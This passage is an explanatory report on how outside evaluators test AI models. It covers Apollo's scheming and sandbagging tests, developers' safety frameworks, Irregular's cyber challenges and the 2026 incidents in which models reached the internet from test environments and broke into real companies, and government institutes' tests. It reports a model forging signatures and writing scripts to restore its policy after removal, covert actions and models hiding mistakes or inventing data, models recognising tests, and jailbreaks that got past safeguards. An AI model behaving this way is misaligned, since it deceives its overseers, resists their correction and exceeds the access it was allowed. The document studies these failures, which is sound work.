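| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | No evidence of substantially higher risk than earlier models |

Until the end of 2025, Apollo could often say that a model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It has not repeated this in its summaries for OpenAI's models since GPT-5.3-Codex did so well at sabotage. It now mostly reports whether a model is worse than its predecessors. This comparison is a weak implicit pass criterion, because each model in a series could be slightly more deceptive than the last and still pass. The predecessors are also mostly the same company's models, so two developers' models could both pass with very different levels of deception.

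Apollo gave its bluntest advice to Anthropic after testing an early version of Claude Opus 4. It advised against deploying the model, even internally, because the model schemed and deceived at high rates. In one test, the model forged a legal commitment with fake signatures and wrote scripts to restore its preferred policy after its removal, though the scripts would probably have failed.

Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares that early version with the one Anthropic released. When Apollo gave no strong instruction, which is closer to ordinary use, the released model schemed about half as often as the early one, but still more than any of Anthropic's Sonnet models. With the strong instruction, there was no significant difference between the two versions. Apollo does not claim that its advice caused the improvement, and further training might have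 produced it anyway.

Apollo later doubted its recommendation. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model, which safety level applied or which safeguards Anthropic planned. It says it should have warned that everyday users were likely to encounter deception, and recommended investigating the cause and training the model further before deployment.

Google has no entry in Apollo's list, but Apollo ran the December tests on Gemini 1.5 Pro and later on newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo can thus test a developer's models without the developer asking it to. More capable models schemed more on average at all three companies, but the results varied widely between tasks. Google DeepMind did not immediately answer TIME's questions about the original results, and Apollo's account does not indicate that Google DeepMind acted on either set. Apollo also does not report what Meta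 did about Muse Spark's recognition of tests.

### Covert actions as a measurable proxy

A test for scheming has to establish that a model hid something in pursuit of a goal, and goals are hard to observe. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a study with Apollo, instead measured "covert actions", defined as the deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information. A model that claims to have finished work it never did would count, whatever its motive. The study found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

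OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about them before acting. Researchers who had not built the training tasks wrote a separate set of 26 evaluations, with more than 180 test environments, to see whether the training carried over.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
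| Deception in ChatGPT-style conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions fell by a factor of about 30, while deception in conversations resembling real use fell by only about half. OpenAI warns against comparing the two directly, because it measured them differently, and does not fully understand why the second fell less. One possible reason is that the models recognised the evaluations. Covert actions increased when the researchers edited a model's written reasoning to remove the thought that this might be a test, and decreased when they inserted that thought. The training also made models more aware of being tested, so some of the thirtyfold improvement may not carry over to real work.

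Neither organisation said what rate would be acceptable. At 0.4%, a model would still act covertly about 4,000 times in a million comparable situations, and OpenAI acknowledged that some of the remaining failures were serious.

Apollo's assessment of GPT-5 used 26 evaluations, and OpenAI describes the results as an update of the study. OpenAI also included the study's scheming tests in a pilot of safety evaluations between developers. In 2026 Apollo listed covert actions, a measure it had developed with OpenAI, among the things it assessed in Muse Spark, a model from OpenAI's competitor Meta. Apollo does not say whether the test environments were the same.

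### Where scheming stands in the frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the company's current division of dangers into three tracked categories, which have thresholds and safeguards, and a looser group of research categories. The tracked categories are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The research categories include sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which OpenAI says it added to put its work on scheming into practice. Apollo had by then contributed to four OpenAI system cards, so it plausibly influenced the choice, but OpenAI does not say that it did.

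The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a danger must meet five criteria for OpenAI to track it, including that it can be measured. Scheming would be hard to measure, though OpenAI may have had other reasons for leaving it out. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI assigned levels for the three tracked categories and put Apollo's findings under an update on sandbagging, without a level or limit.

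Misalignment can affect OpenAI's releases in other ways. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment. This fits the case of GPT-6 Astra, whose Critical cyber level came with an alignment test that can block internal use. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has a risk tier for loss of control, a wider danger than scheming. These rules may soon change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

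Anthropic handles scheming mainly through an alignment assessment, which its system cards keep apart from the tests that its scaling policy requires. For Claude Opus 4.6, it also wrote a separate *Sabotage Risk Report*, which makes claims about what to expect given experience with earlier models, what the alignment assessment found, and why the model could not have undermined that assessment. Apollo's results could strengthen or weaken one of these claims, but the argument does not depend on reaching a particular score. Anthropic's 2026 policy includes high-stakes sabotage as a threat, so the subject is no longer entirely outside the policy.

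In February 2025, Google DeepMind added two capability levels for "instrumental reasoning" to its framework, covering models with enough stealth and awareness of their situation to undermine human control. The framework describes these levels but sets no test score for them. They came two months after Apollo's paper, but the timing is weak evidence that the paper influenced DeepMind, because researchers had worried about deceptive AI for years. Meta's first framework, published the same month as DeepMind's update, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

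xAI is the only developer known to have published a numerical limit. Its August 2025 framework accepted a model for deployment if it lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure. That limit is very lenient, and MASK is not one of Apollo's tests and does not measure whether a model acts against its overseers. So the four developers whose models Apollo has tested do not share a numerical limit, and they even disagree about whether scheming is a subject for research, a claim to be argued, or a capability.

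### Why a pass mark is hard to set

Apollo originally meant its tests to measure capability. It assumed that the strong instruction would make a model's own inclinations irrelevant, so the test would show only whether the model could see that scheming would work. Apollo now thinks the tests measure a mix of capability and inclination. A model that schemes in 70% of runs may be more willing to scheme than one that schemes in 30%, but no better at it. Any scheming shows that a model is capable of it, but this is useless as a threshold because models had already passed it in 2024.

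Apollo regards only one of these tests, a version of the sandbagging test that gives the model no goal, as a clean measure of inclination. It writes that even a high score on every test would leave unclear how the model would behave in real deployments. Apollo therefore finds it hard to base recommendations on the results.

Low scores are also hard to interpret because models can recognize tests. In the copying scenario, models began checking the size of the file that supposedly contained their successor and concluded that it was far too small to be a real model. Others noticed implausible dates. Apollo corrected these details, but a more capable model may notice something else. When Apollo reran the December tests, fewer than 1% of runs contained an explicit statement by the model that it was being tested and would act accordingly. Models recognized that they were being tested far more often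 in later assessments, which used different tests.

Apollo stopped its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model often said that it was being tested, and Apollo did not expect to learn much without lengthy new experiments. It had received a version of the model on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the system card came out, and another two days later. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment, but in a summary that it co-wrote and Anthropic published, both treat the exercise as evidence neither for nor against the model's alignment. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic treated this as a non-event. Anthropic did report it openly, and it had results from its own tests and from Britain's AI Security Institute, but no rule obliged it to wait until an outside evaluator could reach a conclusion.

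The institute's results also show how much recognition depends on the test. In its scenarios, Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, against about 11% for two earlier Claude models. But when the institute showed Opus 4.6 a simulated conversation and a real one and asked which was the test, the model chose correctly 80% of the time, more often than either predecessor.

The same doubt applies to GPT-5.6 Sol. It described its situation as an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI cautions that the model may recognise fewer tests or may only mention them less often. In one sandbagging test, the model was completely wrong about the test's purpose in about 70% of samples, which suggests that it was guessing what the evaluators wanted. In another, Apollo gave it a reason to answer badly, and its accuracy did not drop.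 A developer with a pass mark for sandbagging could have recorded a pass on that test without knowing whether the model would behave the same way outside it.

Some evidence from outside the tests was less reassuring. During Sol's training, many copies of the model instructed themselves to conceal mistakes from the user, writing this into the summaries they used to continue long tasks. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) gives the example of an instruction to invent missing historical data without disclosing it, which closely resembles a covert action as OpenAI and Apollo had defined it. This does not contradict Apollo's finding, which was about catastrophic scheming relative to earlier models, but it shows why a developer would need records of training and internal use as well as test scores.

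AI Lab Watch goes further and argues that behavioural tests cannot really provide strong evidence that a model is not scheming, since a scheming model might act only rarely. A strict limit on the rate of covert actions could do harm if the developer trained the model until it met the limit. This training might make the model honest or teach it to recognise the test, and OpenAI concedes that the two outcomes look the same from the outside.

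Apollo Research (2026) now asks for deeper access, including to a model's internal computations, so that evaluators can look for recognition that the model does not put into words. Developers do not yet have a common standard even for disclosing the misalignment they find, as OpenAI said when it published its own reporting rules in September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

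## Irregular's cyber tests and the fault several developers shared

Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv formerly called Pattern Labs, tests the hacking abilities of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It writes the tests, grades their difficulty and often runs the simulated networks where they take place. In 2026, models from all four companies reached the real internet from Irregular's environments and broke into outside systems, which showed that competing developers depend on the same infrastructure.

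### Flags, scenarios and difficulty grades

A cyber test can have a clearer outcome than a scheming test. Irregular gives the model a goal, a description of its environment and tools such as a command line. The model succeeds if it finds the "flag", a random string hidden in the environment, within a limited number of interactions. Security professionals call this format capture the flag. Irregular writes most of its challenges itself, because solutions to public ones may be in a model's training data.

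In each basic challenge, the model must either find and exploit flaws in software, work without alerting monitoring systems, or reach an objective across a simulated network of devices. A harder suite, CyScenarioBench, requires the model to carry out a whole operation in several stages.

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* describes how the firm grades challenges from 0 to 10. An evaluator who knows the solution scores four components: how hard the code is to read, how hard the flaw is to find, how hard it is to exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the work requires. The overall score is close to the highest of the four. Irregular expects a newcomer to security research to solve challenges below 4, while those at 9 or above usually require the best researchers. The firm wants to be able to tell a developer that a model reliably solves level 3, struggles at level 5 and fails at level 7.

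Irregular checked these grades against 16 challenges from a 2023 competition with more than 2,000 teams. On a logarithmic scale, the grades explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved a challenge and 72% of the variation in how quickly the first team solved it. These results are encouraging, though the sample is small and Irregular selected it. The firm acknowledges that experts may grade the same challenge differently, and that a challenge that is hard for a person may not be hard for a model.

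Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the method to whole operations. The authors of a scenario grade each step before they test any model, and a colleague reviews the grades. They combine the capabilities that a step requires as follows:

step score = ln(Σ eᶜ − (n − 1))

Here c is the score for each capability and n is the number of capabilities. A step that scores 3.0 for exploiting a flaw and 1.9 for staying hidden gets a combined score of 3.2, whereas an ordinary average would be 2.45. The same formula combines the step scores into a scenario score. Irregular then adds as many as two points for the planning needed to coordinate the operation. In its worked example, based on the methods of a Russian espionage group, the hardest of ten steps scores 3.4, which is easy, but the whole operation scores 5.4, which is medium difficulty.

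### How the results bear on a cyber threshold

Irregular tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its suite and grades in February 2025. It later tested GPT-5 for OpenAI, which published the results in the model's system card. Irregular found that GPT-5 planned better than earlier models but was still not a dependable tool for attackers. OpenAI included Irregular's findings in the cybersecurity assessment in the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max system card, alongside three tests of other kinds. It had kept Apollo's earlier findings on o1 separate.

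The difference between single tasks and whole operations matters for OpenAI's thresholds. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 80% of tasks in finding and exploiting flaws and 79% of network tasks, but completed no scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Irregular concluded that the model had trouble combining separate techniques into a full attack without human guidance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* describes the model as very capable in cybersecurity but places it below High. Irregular's result supports that judgement, although OpenAI has not published a rule that a model must complete a scenario to reach High.

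OpenAI had no definitive evidence that its next such model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had reached the High threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule that out. Irregular tested the model with the same two suites, so its results were probably part of the evidence, but the decision depended on how much doubt OpenAI was willing to accept.

OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Irregular's tests of single flaws are relevant to the first condition, and its scenarios to the second. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) in FrontierCyber, a suite based on real systems, compared with 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone still has to judge whether 38% amounts to "many" well-protected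 systems, since that can't be determined from Irregular's grades.

Anthropic's scaling policy no longer refers to cyber operations, but the company still uses cyber tests to design safeguards. A test result that bears on a formal threshold at OpenAI may therefore have no corresponding threshold at Anthropic.

### The incidents of 2026

An unrelated incident led to the discovery of the shared fault. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude had reached the internet from Irregular's environment and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

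Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. In one test, the name of Irregular's fictional target also matched a real domain. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a test built by Irregular.

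| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Earliest known incident, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| May | Google's Gemini enters the systems of three companies |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic reviews its records and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | OpenAI discloses its own case |
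| Early August | Meta discloses a case |
| September | Google confirms its case after a report in the Wall Street Journal |

OpenAI belongs in this group because of an incident Irregular told it about, in which a misconfigured environment let OpenAI's models reach the internet. In its statement of 4 August, OpenAI (2026) calls this incident separate from the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test environment of OpenAI's own, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. The Hugging Face breach therefore does not belong in the group, although the Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026) both treat it as one of Irregular's cases.

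CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* makes a smaller error by including GPT-5.6 Sol among the models in Irregular's tests. OpenAI's statement mentions that model only in connection with a separate incident at Britain's AI Security Institute.

The evidence for Meta and Google is more indirect. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by its evaluator, but ComplexDiscovery noted in August that Meta had not released a full incident report. An Irregular spokesperson described the case as the same environment issue that Anthropic had disclosed. *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed Google's case to the same problem. Google said it had not announced the incident because the model had stopped and done no damage, but it made sure the three companies knew.

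Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says all the disclosures go back to one underlying issue, which originated in a single test scenario. That does not quite fit Anthropic's account, in which the first three incidents involved three different scenarios. Irregular may mean only the scenario whose target shared its name with a real domain. In both accounts, internet access was available by mistake.

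The incidents show that several competitors used the same evaluator's environments. OpenAI writes that Irregular told it of related incidents at other labs "from the same testing environment". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe a fictional target whose name matched a real one, so they probably ran the same scenario. But none of the accounts mentions a common level at which a model becomes too dangerous.

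### What sharing does to error

When several developers rely on one test, a fault in it can mislead all of them at once. The size of the effect is easy to work out with some illustrative numbers, which are not estimates of Irregular's reliability. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared test has a fault that hides a dangerous capability from everyone who uses it. If the test has no such fault, each of four developers still has a 15% chance of missing the problem, independently of the others. The chance that all four miss it is:

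0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15⁴ ≈ 0.0505, or about 5%

A single developer misses the problem with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 0.1925. If the four used separate tests that were each exactly this reliable, and their errors were independent, the chance that all four missed it would be:

0.1925⁴ ≈ 0.0014, or about 0.14%

Sharing a test does not make any one developer's testing worse, but it makes a failure by all four about 37 times as likely as with independent tests. Adding more developers helps very little. With eight, the chance that all of them fail stays at 5% if they share a test, whereas it falls to about two in a million if their tests are independent. Better work by each developer does not help much either, because nearly all of the 5% comes from the shared fault. Cutting the chance of that fault to 1% would lower the chance of joint failure to about 1%.

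The fault of 2026 was a failure to contain the models, and there is no sign that it hid a dangerous capability. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, which is too few to change an average score noticeably. A mistake in grading a scenario's difficulty could do more harm to a threshold decision. If a scenario that Irregular grades as hard for people is easy for models, or the reverse, every developer that relies on the grade will misread its model's result in the same direction.

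The calculation also exaggerates the difference between shared and separate tests. OpenAI has cyber tests besides Irregular's, and they might catch what a faulty shared test missed. Separate tests are also never fully independent, because the people who write them read the same research and may overlook the same things.

### Comparable results and shared corrections

Sharing challenges also helps people compare models. If every developer wrote its own, a model that solved 80% of one company's challenges could be less capable than a model that solved 40% of another's. Irregular designed its grades partly to make challenges from different sources comparable, and a common suite makes it easier to notice when one developer's model is much more capable than the rest.

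A common environment does not guarantee a fair comparison, though. ETV Bharat reports that Gemini stopped after identifying the companies as real and that Claude did not, but one of the Claude models also stopped. When Anthropic reran parts of that episode, the model continued its attack in most of the reruns, so it may have stopped by chance. Google's claim about Gemini is based on three cases, and Google has not described similar reruns.

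The other advantage of a shared environment is that when one developer finds a fault, all of them can correct it. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July, and OpenAI knew about its own case five days later. Irregular informed Google before the end of the month. If the four companies had used separate environments with separate faults, each would have had to find its own fault. As an illustration, if each of four developers independently has a 30% chance of noticing a shared fault, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%.

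The developers did not search independently. Anthropic began its review about six months after the earliest known incident, and only because of OpenAI's trouble with Hugging Face. Its first search missed the January incident, which it found in August while gathering records for METR. Irregular explains that monitoring is difficult because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks that the model is supposed to make. Developers also often want results within two or three days. But Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping models off the internet during a test is a matter of "basic control measures".

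Corrections can also spread through the evaluator. OpenAI plans to give its testing partners recommended security controls, and Anthropic has set requirements partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards. If Irregular adopts either company's rules for all its work, those rules will also cover its tests of competitors' models.

However, a shared correction may introduce a new shared error. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported in August that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests until it had a new way to contain them. Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, because real attackers use the internet. If so, tests without access could make every customer's models look less dangerous than they are.

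## How government institutes test competing developers' models

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart test models for many of the same developers as the private evaluators. In late 2024 they tested a new Anthropic model and, a few weeks later, a new OpenAI model on largely the same tasks. Few evaluators have been in a better position to tell two competitors what score is too high, but neither institute specified such a score.

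### Voluntary agreements

Both bodies began as AI Safety Institutes and dropped the word "safety" in 2025. The American one, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became US CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* records a later name change, though the older name is still more familiar. Its job includes making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons. It also defends American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation.

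The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a memorandum of understanding with each company. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the memoranda give the institute access to models before and after release but are not legally binding. OpenAI calls its agreements with both institutes voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published their first safety frameworks by August 2024, so the American agreements cannot explain the thresholds in those frameworks.

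In May 2026 US CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the government's AI Action Plan. The terms of testing can therefore change with the administration, even for the same developers and models.

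It is unclear whether a developer can stop either institute from publishing a result. The institutes published long technical reports on both models in 2024, but UK AISI withheld its biology findings each time. The reports came out four weeks after Anthropic released its model and 13 days after OpenAI released its own, though the developers had seen the findings before release.

### The same tasks for two competitors

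US AISI and UK AISI (2024) first tested the upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, in four areas: biology, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) then tested OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December, in the first three areas. They may have left out safeguards because the version of o1 they received lacked some of those planned for release.

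Each institute ran its own tests. For cyber capabilities, US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges from four competitions. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 adapted from a competition and 32 written privately. Its experts graded the skill each challenge required on a scale from 0 to 6. Level 1 is the skill of a technical person without security training, level 2 that of an apprentice with one to three years' experience, and level 6 that of a well-resourced state. Almost all the tasks were at levels 1 and 2.

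In biology, US AISI used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical research skills. Where the human experts had tools, it gave the models software for handling DNA sequences. The experts could skip questions but the models could not, so US AISI credited the experts with the score of a random guess on each question they skipped. Compared with this adjusted baseline, Sonnet did slightly better at interpreting DNA and protein sequences, about as well at reading tables, and much worse at planning cloning experiments, troubleshooting protocols and reading figures.

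The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with three reference models: its predecessor and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. For o1, they used the same three plus the upgraded Sonnet, so they could compare each developer's model with a competitor's.

| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | US | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
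| Cyber tasks, level 1 | UK | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Cyber tasks, level 2 | UK | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models | US | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The cyber figures are the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts. The Sonnet test had only 14 tasks at level 2, so the gap between 36% and 29% is a single task. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* warns that small differences may fall within the margin of error. UK AISI's summary of its o1 results in the technical report gives 46% at level 2, but the detailed results give 36%.

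Sonnet's own scores also changed between the two tests. It solved 36% of the level 2 tasks when it was the model under test and 46% when it was a reference model for o1. Its Cybench score rose from 32.5% to 35%, a difference of one challenge. The first test used a pre-release version of Sonnet, and for the second UK AISI had changed a prompt and counted one task fewer at level 2. A developer with a 40% limit at level 2 would have stopped Sonnet after the second test but not the first.

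None of the models solved any of the 16 Cybench challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes. But the models had at most 100 messages per attempt, and UK AISI acknowledged that it could not estimate the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had.

The institutes did not give Sonnet an overall grade. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes o1 as largely "on par" with the reference models, except that it solved three cryptography challenges that no other model did. This might well reassure readers, since the reference models were already on the market. But if being on par with those models became an implicit pass criterion, it would have the same weakness as Apollo Research's comparisons between successive models.

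Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1 and the reference models attempting the Cybench challenges. They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and how the models might perform in real operations. The experts had seen two competitors' models work on the same problems, and may have formed their own ideas about which results were worrying. They could in principle have shared these with either company, though there is no record that they did.

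### Results without a verdict

In both technical reports, the institutes warn readers not to treat the findings as an indication of whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release". They describe the work as a partial measurement of capability and say that judging the risk would require other information. The reports therefore contain no pass level, even an informal one.

In the safeguard tests of Sonnet, US AISI tried publicly known jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and got past the built-in safeguards in most cases. UK AISI also tried private jailbreaks and routinely got past the safeguards. Anthropic had these findings before it released the model. NIST noted that other companies' safeguards were vulnerable too, and that a developer may have further protections. The institutes had not said what rate of successful jailbreaks would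 be acceptable, so Anthropic could not have failed the test.

The Center for AI Policy's *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* supplied the missing judgment, finding that the same biology and safeguard results raised "alarming questions". Anthropic and the institutes could have disagreed with that interpretation while accepting all the numbers.

The developers applied their own rules. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* reports safety evaluations under the company's scaling policy and presents the joint test as part of the company's work with outside experts. OpenAI's rules allowed it to deploy a model only if the model scored "medium" or below on OpenAI's own scale with safeguards in place (OpenAI, 2024). A government result could affect that decision only by persuading OpenAI to change the score. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although UK AISI had been unable to verify the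 model's final safeguards, so OpenAI did not treat the institute's confirmation as a condition of release.

The institutes have had more visible influence on safeguards than on thresholds. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that in 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased safeguard prototypes, models without guard rails and access to its internal safety monitors. OpenAI also learned of two flaws in its agent product through its work with the American centre. Its engineers had thought the flaws useless to an attacker, but researchers combined them with a known technique and took over another user's agent about half the time. At Anthropic, the government teams found a jailbreak serious enough that the company redesigned its safeguards instead of patching them.

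These findings led to changes because nobody had to agree on a threshold first. A successful break-in is clearly a fault, whereas a score of 36% on apprentice-level tasks needs interpretation. The institutes could also test one company's safeguards with an attack that worked on another's. That would make the companies' protections more alike over time, although CyberScoop does not report a case of it.

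### How Inspect spreads test designs

UK AISI has made it easier to repeat a test elsewhere by releasing Inspect, its software for running evaluations, as open source. Inspect sends prompts to a model, gives agents their tools, handles errors and keeps logs. An evaluator can combine a test's task, tools and scoring rule in code that someone else can then run on a different model.

US AISI, for example, ran the same version of Cybench, a benchmark created by researchers at Stanford University, on o1 and on earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It had first changed the benchmark's code to use agents based on Inspect, which is British software, and fixed errors in some of the challenges.

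Developers who copy a test's code can also copy its assumptions about how many messages or how much computing power a model should get. In the Cybench tests, o1 kept solving challenges as the number of messages grew, after the other models had levelled off, so a lower limit would have hidden some of its lead. UK AISI has since reported that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve and the apparent speed of progress at the frontier. If several developers adopt a test with its default limits, they may all underestimate their models in the same way.

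UK AISI's reports describe only a few of its 32 private cyber tasks, so other evaluators can reuse the format and the grading scale but not the tasks. A test's scoring rule determines whether the model found the hidden flag, but Inspect users decide for themselves how many flags would make the model too dangerous to release.

### The 32-step network attack

By 2026, UK AISI had a much harder cyber test than the ones it had used on Sonnet and o1. The model has to carry out a simulated 32-step network attack. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. In May, a version of the model saved later in its development completed it in six of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten.

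Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. Three successes give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the true success rate. For the difference between three and six successes, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.37, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. The results show that models from two competing developers could complete the whole attack, which is more important than their order. Under the scoring rule that the institutes used for cyber tasks in 2024, all three models would have been counted as solving the task.

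A long attack also makes the final score very sensitive to small improvements. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same chance p of getting each step right, that the steps are independent, and that one mistake ends the attempt. The chance of completing the attack is then:

P(complete) = p³²

A model that completes 30% of its attempts would succeed at about 96.3% of steps, and one that completes 60% would succeed at about 98.4%. The completion rate doubles when errors per step fall from 3.7% to 1.6%. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these are not estimates for Mythos or GPT-5.5. But the example shows why a developer that waited for a high completion rate might have little time between the first success and a model that can attack reliably.

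The results could not trigger a formal cyber threshold at Anthropic, which had removed cyber operations from its scaling policy two months before the first results. OpenAI does have cyber thresholds, but it had already treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in February, so the April and May results cannot have prompted its first use of that level. They could have informed its later decision that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, although no available evidence establishes that OpenAI cited the range for that purpose. Even a perfect score would not show that the simulated network was as well protected as the targets OpenAI has in mind for Critical.

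UK AISI has not set a pass level for the range. Developers can learn from it that a competitor's model is at least as capable as theirs, and may then feel pressure to adopt similar safeguards. Irregular's scenarios, which several developers share, serve much the same purpose.

### METR and the international network

The public and private evaluators also work together. METR has a partnership with UK AISI and lists it as a funder. METR also has a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. METR's threat models could therefore reach developers through a government as well as through its own evaluations. If UK AISI and METR came to similar views about a model, a developer should not treat those views as fully independent.

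METR's membership in NIST's AI consortium is weaker evidence of an exchange. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the consortium had grown to about 280 members, but that NIST had not published records of the group's meetings, goals or achievements. It is therefore hard to say what, if anything, METR shared there.

The institutes work together in a network founded in November 2024, which includes Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. That autumn, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three public benchmarks on Meta's Llama 3.1 and met weekly to discuss the work. NIST says they wanted to learn how to run a test jointly, not to produce new results. They knew that some of the benchmarks were probably already too easy.

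By early 2026 the members agreed on several principles, such as setting clear objectives and reporting uncertainty. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, they had not agreed on whether evaluations should use "risk models", which are similar to threat models and describe how a measured ability could lead to real harm. Without a risk model, an evaluator can report that an AI model scored 60% but has little basis for judging whether that score is dangerous.

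The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that agreement between the institutes should make evaluations easier to compare. The document is for third-party evaluators and covers tests that a computer can grade, such as multiple-choice questions and written answers marked by another model.

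*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to start by stating the reason for the test and precisely defining the ability it should measure. They then choose a benchmark and check its quality. To get the best performance from a model without distorting the result, they should divide the questions into separate sets: perhaps two to five questions for exploration, 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. The network recommends frameworks such as Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot for running the tests.

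For comparability, it recommends that evaluators always grade answers by the same criteria, but it notes that they may need different prompts for different models, since a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable. Two developers that follow this advice could run tests that look different and still get comparable scores.

The document does not cover how to interpret results, so it does not recommend any pass level. It suggests human baselines because they help readers tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. This suggestion could encourage more evaluators to use an expert baseline, as SecureBio does.

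It also leaves out most of the tests that bear on developers' hardest threshold decisions, including agent tasks, uplift studies with human participants, safeguard tests and tests of a model's inclinations. It refers readers to NIST and METR, among others, for agent tests and to the RAND Corporation for uplift studies. The governments have so far agreed on the simpler tests and still look partly to private evaluators and researchers for the rest.

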